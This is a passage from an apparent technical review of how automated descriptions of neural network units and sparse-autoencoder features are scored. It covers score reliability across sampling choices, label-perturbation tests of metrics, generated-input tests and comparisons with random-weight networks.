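| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

For draws, the group used the simplest version of the ICC. With k scores per feature, it is

ICC(1) = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

where B is k times the variance of the features' averages, and W is the average variance of a single feature's scores. For the first two columns of scores, B is 0.097 and W is 0.0025, so the ICC is 0.95. If every score in the second draw is 0.5 lower, B is the same but W rises to 0.128, and the ICC falls to −0.14. The features are still in exactly the same order.

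The second measure, top-k Jaccard lift, compares lists of the k highest-scoring features. The Jaccard index divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists drawn from N features have an index of about k / (2N − k), and the lift is the observed index divided by this value. With k = 10 and N = 239, the chance value is 0.021. Two lists that share one feature have an index of 1/19, or 0.053, and a lift of 2.5.

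### Which choices changed the scores

The table gives the ICC for each choice and metric, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Choice | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
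| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly changed its simulation or detection score, so these scores seem to reflect meaning. Simulation scores showed almost no agreement between one draw of texts and another. Detection scores were the most stable overall, but they were also inconsistent across draws and corpora.

The paraphrase results overstate reliability. All four wordings were scored on the same texts, so a feature that happened to get easy texts scored well four times, and this luck counted in the ICC as a lasting difference between features. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases as well as scoring them. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia instead, the ICC was 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, close to the original results, but it fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

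The lists of the ten highest-scoring features show a similar pattern. Between draws, the lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the lists overlapped no more than random lists would. Between paraphrases on Pythia, the lifts correspond to seven shared features out of ten for simulation and nine for detection. Between explainers, the top ten for detection shared only one feature, despite an ICC of 0.75. This may be partly because detection used yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten random texts, so scores usually move in steps of 0.05 and many features tie for the last places on the list.

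Anyone who picks features for closer study from such a list should therefore expect a new draw to produce a different one. The average detection score would not have shown this, since on Pythia it stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws.

### A shift shared by all features

Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions. For simulation and purity, this isn't true of the draws:

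| Average score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

If each feature had its own random texts, lucky and unlucky draws would nearly cancel out over 239 features, and the average on Pythia would typically move by about 0.02, but it moved by as much as 0.65. The two models also show almost the same pattern, although their features are different. Something must have affected all features in a draw together. Perhaps each draw took the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts, for example more from the top in one draw than in another, but this is a guess.

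The ICC in the draw row is unsuitable for such data. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that when repeated measurements have different averages, ICC(1) estimates

(σ²r − σ²c/k) / (σ²r + σ²c + σ²v − σ²c/k)

where σ²r is the variance of the features' true scores, σ²c the variance of the shared shifts and σ²v the remaining noise. The value turns negative when the shifts are large enough, as in the four-feature example. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* interprets its negative values as rankings that are less consistent than chance. According to Liljequist and colleagues, a negative ICC(1) is simply a bad estimate, since the true value cannot be below zero.

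They recommend also reporting a consistency ICC, σ²r / (σ²r + σ²v), which ignores shared shifts. The published averages and standard deviations give rough estimates of about 0.12 for both simulation and purity on Pythia, and about 0.04 for simulation and 0.01 for purity on Apertus. The scores are still very unreliable by this measure, so the paper's main finding about draws holds.

### Similar features or too few texts

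A low ICC can mean that the measurement is noisy or that the features hardly differ. For detection across draws, both seem to be true. The features' scores on Pythia have a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06 in each draw. With an ICC of 0.18, the true scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the features' scores would differ little even if they were measured perfectly.

Twenty texts are also too few to measure such small differences. An average detection score of 0.62 could arise if the scorer recognised 24% of the activating texts and never flagged a random one. The random choice of ten activating texts per feature would then produce a standard deviation of about 0.07, more than the observed spread. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts per feature when they estimated the cost of scoring. They found detection and fuzzing at least five times cheaper than simulation.

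Averaging over draws can reduce this noise. If one draw has reliability ρ, the average of m independent draws has

ρ(m) = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For detection on Pythia, five draws would raise the reliability from 0.18 to 0.52. The next table shows how many draws it would take to reach 0.75, the lower limit of "good". The rows for simulation and purity are rough because they use the consistency estimates.

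| Metric | Draws needed, Pythia | Draws needed, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 22 | about 70 |
| Detection | 14 | 40 |
| Fuzzing | 6 | 16 |
| Purity | 23 | Hundreds |

The formula assumes independent draws, but these all come from one pool of 100 texts, much as bootstrap resamples come from one sample, so the larger numbers would require a larger pool. Scoring one description on all the available texts would be simpler. Averaging the group's draws would also mix scores of different descriptions, because the explainer wrote a new one each time, and it would not correct a bias that every draw shares, such as one caused by a scorer that misreads the task.

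### How little the architecture explains

To compare the choices, van der Ben and colleagues split the variance in scores into components. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 50% to the draw, 38% to the corpus, 5% to the explainer, 4% to the paraphrase and 2% to the architecture. The architecture's share is at most 3% for every metric on both models, except detection on Apertus, where it is 15%. These numbers come from the appendix, and the main text gives some different ones, including 59% for the draw and 11% for detection on Apertus.

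Each percentage is a share of the variance attributed to the five choices, so "50%" means half of that variance. The paper describes the percentages as shares of the total variance, but they add up to about 100% without any share for differences between features, which the paper's formula includes in the total.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the corpus share seems to include changes in individual features as well as shifts in the average score. The architecture can only shift the average, because a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another. Average purity on Pythia is almost the same on all four corpora (0.62 to 0.63), yet the corpus accounts for 24% of the variance. Changes in individual features largely cancel out in an average over 250 of them, so they have little bearing on whether a comparison of two averages is reliable.

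Some architectures differed. On Pythia, the standard SAE averaged 0.76 for simulation, and the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested groups of features, averaged 0.60. This gap is about five times its standard error. The group measured it as 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, and found almost no gap for fuzzing.

On Apertus, the paper reports average detection scores of 0.70 for the main SAE (BatchTopK) and 0.62 for the other two. It calls all differences between architectures small, but the gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka is about 0.7 standard deviations. The architecture may not be the cause of this gap at all, because the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.62 in the explainer test, where the corpus, explainer and scorer should have been the same. The difference between the two BatchTopK runs is too large to come from a different random sample of features, so some other setting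 probably changed.

These results support the paper's warning about comparing scores from different papers. In most tests on Pythia's BatchTopK SAE with the Pile, the group used the ten most activating texts, and the average simulation score was between 0.63 and 0.75. With ten random texts from the top 100, the average was 0.19 over five draws. Two papers that differ only in how they choose the texts could report scores much further apart than those of any two architectures here. Comparisons within one paper are safer if every SAE goes through the same procedure, because a shift that affects all of them equally cancels out.

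### Similar descriptions with different scores

The group tested whether it could detect unstable scores from changes in wording, since comparing two descriptions takes far less compute than rerunning a scorer. It measured similarity with BERTScore and with the cosine similarity of the descriptions' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). On Pythia, the average cosine similarity was 0.94 between paraphrases, 0.89 between draws, 0.85 between explainers and 0.84 between corpora. Draws had the second most similar descriptions but the least reliable simulation scores.

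For example, the explainer described one Pythia feature as "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" in three of the five draws. The simulation scores for these three draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 each time. Since the description was the same, the differences in simulation score must have come from the test texts or from randomness in the scorer. Comparing descriptions can't detect either cause. Rerunning the scorer with the same description and texts would have separated the two, but the paper reports no such rerun.

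The similarity measure also failed by scoring seemingly unrelated descriptions as similar. For one feature on Apertus, the four corpora produced descriptions about titles and headings, the end of a phrase, passive constructions, and assembly language (low-level program code). The paper finds no obvious common concept in them, yet their average cosine similarity was 0.81, close to the overall average of 0.82 between corpora on Apertus. A similarity in the low 0.80s is therefore weak evidence that two descriptions mean the same thing. The paper gives no baseline for the similarity between descriptions of two different features.

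A description can keep its wording and still get a very different score on other inputs. Change rates, such as those that Srivastava and colleagues computed for MILAN, therefore don't measure all of the instability.

### Domains, fuzzing and the scorer

A low ICC across corpora may only mean that a feature responds to different things in different kinds of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for units of BERT. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that agreement is also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The argument is good, but they support it with a top-ten lift of 0.68 "on both models", whereas their results table gives 0.68 as the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia and 0.97 as the average for Apertus. The corpus test also used different texts for each score, so it includes the same sampling noise as the draw test. Several draws within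 each corpus would show how much disagreement remains beyond that noise.

Fuzzing had the highest ICC of any metric across draws and the largest overlap between top-ten lists, with lifts of 6.2 on Pythia and 4.5 on Apertus, although the paper calls it unreliable across all conditions. Its main weakness was paraphrasing, where its ICC was only 0.24 and 0.27. This makes it a poor measure of what a description means, because the score changes when only the wording does.

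Fuzzing barely worked in these experiments. Average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, so they held little signal for an ICC to measure. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. The poor results here don't show that fuzzing is unreliable in general, because they could come from the short, 32-token texts, the scorer or the prompt. The marks around tokens may also give the scorer cues unrelated to the description.

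The same caution applies to simulation. The paper describes it as predicting an activation for every token, but the printed prompt calls for a single number per text. Predicting one number per text is a different test from the one Bills and colleagues introduced.

The group did not vary the scorer or the layer. It left out the scorer because earlier work had studied it, and that work gives mixed results. Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings of texts with those of GPT-4o. Among texts that GPT-4o rated as clearly showing a concept, GPT-4o mini gave the same rating to 79%, while the smallest Llama model they tested did so for 21%. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores, but two scorers can give the same distribution of scores and still rank the features differently.

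*C²R* (2026), which introduces a training method for SAEs, reports correlations above 0.81 between scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Both models come from the same company, so they may share errors. The paper also compared GPT-5-mini with three human annotators on 30 features. The model and the annotators agreed on 97.3% of individual predictions, but the correlation between their resulting scores was only 0.74. Each annotator made 450 predictions, or about 15 per feature, so a single disagreement could noticeably change a score.

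### A check before comparing scores

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before interpreting a difference in scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one choice, and computes the ICC and the top-k Jaccard lift. The check passes if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. They recommend starting with random draws, which take the least effort to repeat and often caused the most instability. None of the four metrics reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model.

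The lift threshold is very lenient. With 239 features and lists of ten, a lift of 2 means that two lists share less than one feature on average. Fuzzing passes easily across draws with about two shared features out of ten, but a new draw would still replace most of the ten features someone had planned to study. The number of shared features would be easier to interpret than the lift.

The ICC threshold also needs care. Koo and Li advise judging reliability by the confidence interval and using at least three raters where possible. The explainer test had only two explainers, and the interval for fuzzing on Pythia runs from −0.13 to 0.65, which could mean no agreement or moderate agreement. Koo and Li also ask researchers to state which version of the ICC they used. As the draws show, the version can determine whether a shared shift looks like a complete loss of order.

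The paper also proposes a minimum reporting checklist:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating texts and how the researchers selected them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model |
| Stability | The ICC, the top-k Jaccard lift or both |

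The checklist omits the scorer, its prompt and the number of test texts that don't activate the feature. All three can change a score, and a reader would need them to repeat the evaluation. As the group points out, passing the stability check is only a minimum condition. A score could be perfectly stable and still be just as high for features of a network with random weights.

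## Changing the concept labels to test the score itself

A score that stays the same from one draw of texts to the next may be a good measure of the description, or it may barely depend on it. One test is to make a description worse on purpose and see whether its score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics this way and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Each metric is a formula that turns activations and concept labels into a score.

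They began by rewriting 19 published evaluation methods in a common form. Each method uses a metric to compare two lists, both with an entry for every input in the probing dataset. One list holds the unit's activations, and the other holds concept labels, which record whether each input shows what the description names. The labels can come from people, an annotated dataset or a model, and this choice is separate from the choice of metric.

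Many studies show raters the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. In this form, such a study measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that show the concept. It leaves out precision, the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit. (Yan and colleagues use the two names the other way round in their work on convergence rates, because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept.)

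Suppose a unit responds only to pets, and the probing dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score, and precision gives one to "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out "pet".

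### Removing and adding labels

The same check works without a list of broader and narrower concepts. To simulate a description that is too narrow, the missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability 1/2. To simulate one that is too broad, the extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs that lack it, roughly doubling the number that have it. If m of n inputs have the label at the start, each of the others receives it with probability m / (n − m).

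The table below uses an example with 10,000 inputs, of which 10 show the concept, and a unit that is active on exactly those 10. Every metric is 1 before any labels change. The values in the table are calculated from the metrics' formulas after exactly five labels are removed or ten are added. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the mean activation difference is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

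| Metric | Five labels removed | Ten false labels added |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

With ten false labels, half of the labelled inputs do not activate the unit, and IoU falls to 10/20. Accuracy falls only to 9,990/10,000 because it also counts the 9,980 inputs on which the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. This fall of 0.001 is much smaller than the worst-case sampling error of accuracy for a dataset of this size.

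This happens because the concept is rare. If the unit were active and the concept present on half of the inputs, doubling the labels would reduce accuracy to about 0.5. For a perfectly described unit, the fall in accuracy equals the share of inputs that show the concept, so it approaches zero as the concept gets rarer. IoU falls by half no matter how rare the concept is. Each ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the images, and many SAE features are active far less often than that.

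### Which metrics pass

Oikarinen and colleagues count a unit as a success if its score falls by more than 0.001, after rescaling the metric to run from 0 to 1. A metric passes if more than 90% of units are successes in each test. This must hold both for simulated units that match their concept perfectly and for real units, averaged over eight combinations of network and layer. The next table gives the results for real units.

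| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
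| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

The percentages are easy to misread because a metric that is insensitive to the change can still reach about 50%. Deleting random labels slightly raises precision for some units and slightly lowers it for others, so precision falls about half the time.

Correlation passes when it uses all inputs but fails with top-and-random sampling, the scheme that OpenAI used for its neuron descriptions. The sample here consisted of 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the unit most and 25 random ones. If one input in 1,000 has a false label, the 25 random inputs include a falsely labelled one only 2.5% of the time. In the simulation for concepts of that frequency, the score fell in 2.7% of cases. On real units, the extra-labels result was between 45% and 51% in six of the eight settings, no better than chance.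 The average reached 60% only because of the other two settings, which used bird attributes, such as wing colour, that each appear in at least 5% of images.

Detection scores probably have the same weakness. When half of the test texts activate the feature and half are random, as in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, detection accuracy estimates balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive inputs. Balanced accuracy scored 98.7% in the test with missing labels and 53.7% in the test with extra labels. EleutherAI, a research group that develops such scores, also describes simulation and several alternatives as biased towards recall, because random counterexamples give only a weak signal about precision. Detection was the most stable score in the tests by van der Ben and colleagues, but a feature for pets could keep nearly all of its detection score if it were described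 as "animal".

AUC has two versions. The one in the table uses the concept labels to predict whether the unit is active, and it can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. The version in the INVERT method uses activations to predict the concept. It has the same problem with descriptions that are too narrow, and got only 52.8% on the missing labels test. Collecting equal numbers of images with and without the concept would not help much. For the pet unit, random images without dogs include few cats, so "dog" would still score close to 1. The harmonic mean of the two versions passed both tests on simulated units.

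Random labels only stand in for descriptions that people might write, so the group repeated the extra-labels test on 1,000 ImageNet classes, replacing each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same metrics passed, and recall still never fell. The paper calls the results essentially identical, but some failing metrics did noticeably better, with AUC rising from 17% to 52% and top-and-random correlation from 47% to 70%. Random extra labels seem to be a somewhat harsher test than realistic overbroad descriptions.

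The averages also hide a failure of IoU and F1 on the output units of a scene classifier, where both scores fell for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test. This is probably because of the threshold that decides when a unit counts as active, which the group chose separately for each metric. Suppose the threshold marks 4 images and the concept appears in 100, including those 4. The IoU is 4/100 = 0.04. If half of the labels are removed, an average outcome is 2 / (50 + 4 − 2) = 0.038, which is almost the same, and if three of the four marked images keep their labels, the IoU rises to 0.059. So IoU detects a description that is too narrow only if the threshold marks enough of the inputs that the concept covers. Correlation, which has no such threshold, fell for 99% of the same units.

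### Units whose concept is known

A metric should also rank the right description above the wrong ones. To check this, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concept was known, mostly the output units of image classifiers and language models. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description and measured how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect separation and guessing gives about 0. Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU and F1 both 0.81, recall 0.67, and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

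Precision, which fails the missing-labels test, scored 0.80 here, nearly as high as IoU. Much of this is due to the candidate list. When the labels were correct and the 1,000 ImageNet classes were the only candidates, almost every metric scored above 0.99 on the output units of a vision transformer. The group then added 400 broader categories as both candidates and units.

| Metric | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories |
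|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| IoU and F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Recall collapsed because a category such as "animal" gets a perfect score for every unit that stands for an animal. A robustness study that uses known units therefore needs to include broader and narrower versions of each concept among the candidates, or the test will be too easy.

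Such units may be easier to describe than hidden ones, because training pushes an output unit to match one label, and that label is on the list of candidates. A hidden unit may respond to several things or to a pattern that has no name. The label tests did include hidden units, but the group had to choose a "correct" concept for each and chose the one with the highest IoU. IoU then passed on almost all of these units, but that result is partly circular.

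Cosine similarity has a flaw that neither label test detects. Adding 1 to every activation of a unit makes no real difference, because the next layer can cancel it out. But when the group did this to a network trained to recognise bird attributes, cosine similarity's result in the ranking test fell from 0.90 to 0.04. (The paper's text gives 99% and 0.9% for the same experiment, which doesn't match its table.) Correlation's result didn't change, because correlation subtracts the average activation first.

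Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. Even a good metric gives inaccurate scores if the labels are wrong, especially for rare concepts. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured an error rate of about 13% per label on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, raters with that error rate would wrongly mark it as present in about 1,300 others, and a perfect description would get an IoU of 0.007.

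Labels for a whole dataset are also expensive, at about $600 for one unit and one description with three raters per image. This is why so many studies use only the top images. The crowdsourcing paper instead uses importance sampling, which favours images that are likely to matter and then corrects for having favoured them. It estimates the correlation as

ρ ≈ (1/|S|) · Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) · aᵢ · cᵢ

where S is the sample, and aᵢ and cᵢ are the activation and the concept label for image i, both standardised. The probability of choosing the image is qᵢ, and under uniform sampling it would be pᵢ. An image that is ten times as likely to be in the sample as under uniform sampling therefore counts for a tenth as much. Top-and-random sampling also favours active inputs but leaves out this weight. The method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same error, and a better way of combining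 ratings saved another factor of five.

With this procedure, the group compared five description methods on 100 hidden units from each of two image classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect had 0.16, and INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA had about 0.12 each. Label noise lowers these numbers, but they are still very low for methods whose descriptions often look convincing next to a unit's top images. The group suspects that Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA write overly specific descriptions because they focus on those images.

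### High scores that did not hold up

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gave the first clear sign of a problem with top-and-random scores. Huang, Geiger and colleagues took 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and tested each for two kinds of error. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated on them. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description.

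Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. Pairing descriptions with random neurons gave 0.00, so the descriptions contained some information. But on average, neurons did not activate on about a third of the examples that fit their descriptions, and half of the text that activated them didn't fit. One neuron with the description "days of the week" also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not respond to some days of the week that didn't follow "on". Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to "drastic" and "major".

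These descriptions had high scores because each score came from ten texts, five of them random. The paper gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random texts does, so the score almost never reflects the error.

Counting any activation above zero as active makes the results a little harsher than necessary, because missing a weak activation lowers recall as much as missing a strong one. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 300 descriptions had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to hide a relationship. Puri and colleagues later avoided this problem by comparing the Llama 3.1 8B neuron descriptions with the top 10% of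 simulation scores to the whole sample. The top descriptions were only marginally better on two other measures of fit and had lower purity.

The 2023 study also tested whether the neurons play a causal role. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". As the model processed such a sentence, the researchers replaced the activations of chosen neurons with those from the same sentence about another country. If the neurons encode the location, the model should name the other country's capital. Choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions and scores worked about as well as random choice on most tasks, with numbers as the exception. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the model did contain neurons with the expected effect, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

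The causal result does not show that the descriptions are false, because OpenAI presented them only as accounts of which text activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. A neuron that activates on full stops, for example, might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences. The result matters mainly to people who want to use descriptions to choose which neurons to edit.

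### Building new inputs to test a description

Instead of labelling existing inputs, a tester can create new ones from the description. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, make this part of the description method itself:

1. Keep only units with a clear preference, meaning that the activation at the 99th percentile is more than ten times the median. Take the 20 images that activate the unit most and crop each to its most active region.
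2. Group similar crops and use CLIP to choose two phrases for each group. These phrases are the hypotheses.
3. Have a text-to-image model draw new pictures from each phrase.
4. Compute the activation rate, which is the share of new pictures that activate the unit more than 99% of the probing images do. Discard phrases with low rates.

For one unit, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26, although both phrases came from the unit's top images. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method's average rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 46% for MILAN. On a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generated pictures, the method's average was 75%, compared with 43% for CLIP-Dissect.

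These averages overstate the method's performance because it discards every hypothesis whose rate is below the initial average, then recomputes the average from the rest. With only the two phrases above, the average would rise from 0.62 to 0.98 without any improvement in either. Without this last step, the ResNet-50 result falls to 73%, which is a fairer number to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%, though it still excludes units without a clear preference. With no selection, grouping or verification, the rate is 46%, lower than CLIP-Dissect's. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing which units and phrases to keep. This helps someone who wants a short list of reliable descriptions, but it doesn't mean that the method describes a given unit better. Ji and colleagues don't report how many hypotheses they discarded.

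The activation rate itself is also a problem because it measures only precision, or whether inputs that show the concept activate the unit. It therefore gives "dog" a perfect score for the pet unit. For one unit of a vision transformer, the method's output includes "short dense coat", where CLIP-Dissect gives a broader label such as "dog". The paper presents the finer description as an improvement, and it may be one, but the unit might respond just as strongly to long-haired dogs, and testing it on pictures of short coats would not show this. Grouping the top images helps a little because a unit can get several phrases, but only for patterns that appear among its top 20 images.

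According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), tests that generate text have the same bias and give high scores to ideal or slightly narrow descriptions, while tests in which a model has to recognise known activating texts favour ideal or slightly broad ones. The generator can narrow the test further. EleutherAI points out that a language model asked for sentences with "stop" might write the word only after "don't" and never after "won't". The test would then miss part of the feature's behaviour.

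Generated inputs are good at exposing descriptions that are too broad. Puri and colleagues examined a feature that responds to the idiom "under one's belt" but was described only as "belt". The description did well on natural texts that strongly activated the feature, because they contained the word. Newly written texts about belts didn't activate the feature.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on natural ones, then combining the two as F1, as the 2023 study of GPT-4's descriptions did. To measure recall for the transformer unit, one would take natural images that activate it and count how many show a short dense coat. Those images should include moderate activations as well as the strongest, since a description written from the top 20 images will usually fit them.

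## Comparing with random networks and random features

A description can fit a unit well even if the unit reflects nothing the network learned, because some units in an untrained network may also be easy to describe. Researchers check for this with a null model, which is a version of the system without the property they think explains the result. If descriptions of a random network score as well as those of a trained one, a high score alone is not evidence that training produced anything interesting. Adebayo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to saliency maps.

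### Rotating the units of an image classifier

Bau and colleagues used an early form of this baseline in 2017. They wanted to know whether single units are special or whether any random mixture of units would match a concept equally well. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained to classify scenes, and multiplied the activations f(x) by a random rotation matrix Q:

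r = Q f(x)

Each entry of r is a new unit, a weighted sum of all the old ones. Suppose a layer had only two units, a for buses and b for grass. A rotation by 45 degrees would replace them with (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, and the second would respond to both buses and grass. The next layer can undo the rotation by applying Qᵀ first, so no information is lost and the network's outputs stay the same.

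The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original ones, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. So the units in this layer were much easier to describe than arbitrary directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such difference in BERT, where annotators saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as for units. The studies used different networks and different measures, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

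A comparison with random directions must also treat both sides equally. Network Dissection does this by giving every unit, rotated or not, its own threshold. Equal treatment is harder to get right with SAE features, as the 2023 post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* points out. Unlike a plain random direction, an SAE feature has a learned cutoff that removes weak, noisy activations. The feature might score higher only because of this cutoff, so the random direction should get one too.

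Bau and colleagues also counted detectors at different stages of training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps, which is good evidence that training produced them.

### Language models with random weights

A rotation keeps everything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the learning instead. Heap and colleagues presented the study at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

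| Version | Token embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Initial values, before any training | Initial values, before any training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned values | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned values |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned values |
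| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

A token embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. In the three random networks, a token gets the same embedding every time, so the activations still carry information about which token the network is processing. In the control, the activations carry almost no information about the text, although the rest of the network is fully trained.

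For each SAE, the group drew 100 features at random. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near an AUROC of 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. Across the other model sizes, the random networks were generally closer to the trained one than to the control, both in these scores and in how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

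The control shows that the scoring procedure doesn't give high scores indiscriminately. To score high, a description has to match some regularity in the activations, but that regularity can exist without training.

The group checked several other explanations. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results on two of the models, as did changing the SAE size on a third model. In Pythia-1B, the scores stayed about the same even for a tiny SAE that reconstructed the activations poorly. But they fell sharply in later layers for an SAE trained on only a million tokens, so the score can detect some SAE failures.

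The results are better evidence that there is no large gap than that the averages are equal. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages of 100 features has a standard error of about 0.02, so the comparison could easily miss a gap of a few hundredths. The group estimated the variation between random seeds for the 70-million-parameter model.

### What the random features respond to

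Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to have simpler features, and they used token entropy to measure this. They took the texts that activate a feature most and computed the share p(t) of its total activation that falls on each token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A feature that activates only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

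Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, as one would expect if later layers combine words into broader concepts. It was mostly lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way. Even deep in the random networks, features tended to activate on only one or a few tokens.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature represents an abstract concept, since the control had the highest entropy and its features were meaningless. Looking at entropy and description scores together shows a difference between the trained and random versions of the largest model that the average score doesn't. In the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores, so the descriptions worked mainly for features that track a few tokens. The trained model also had features with high entropy and high scores, which respond to many different tokens in ways that a description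 can still predict.

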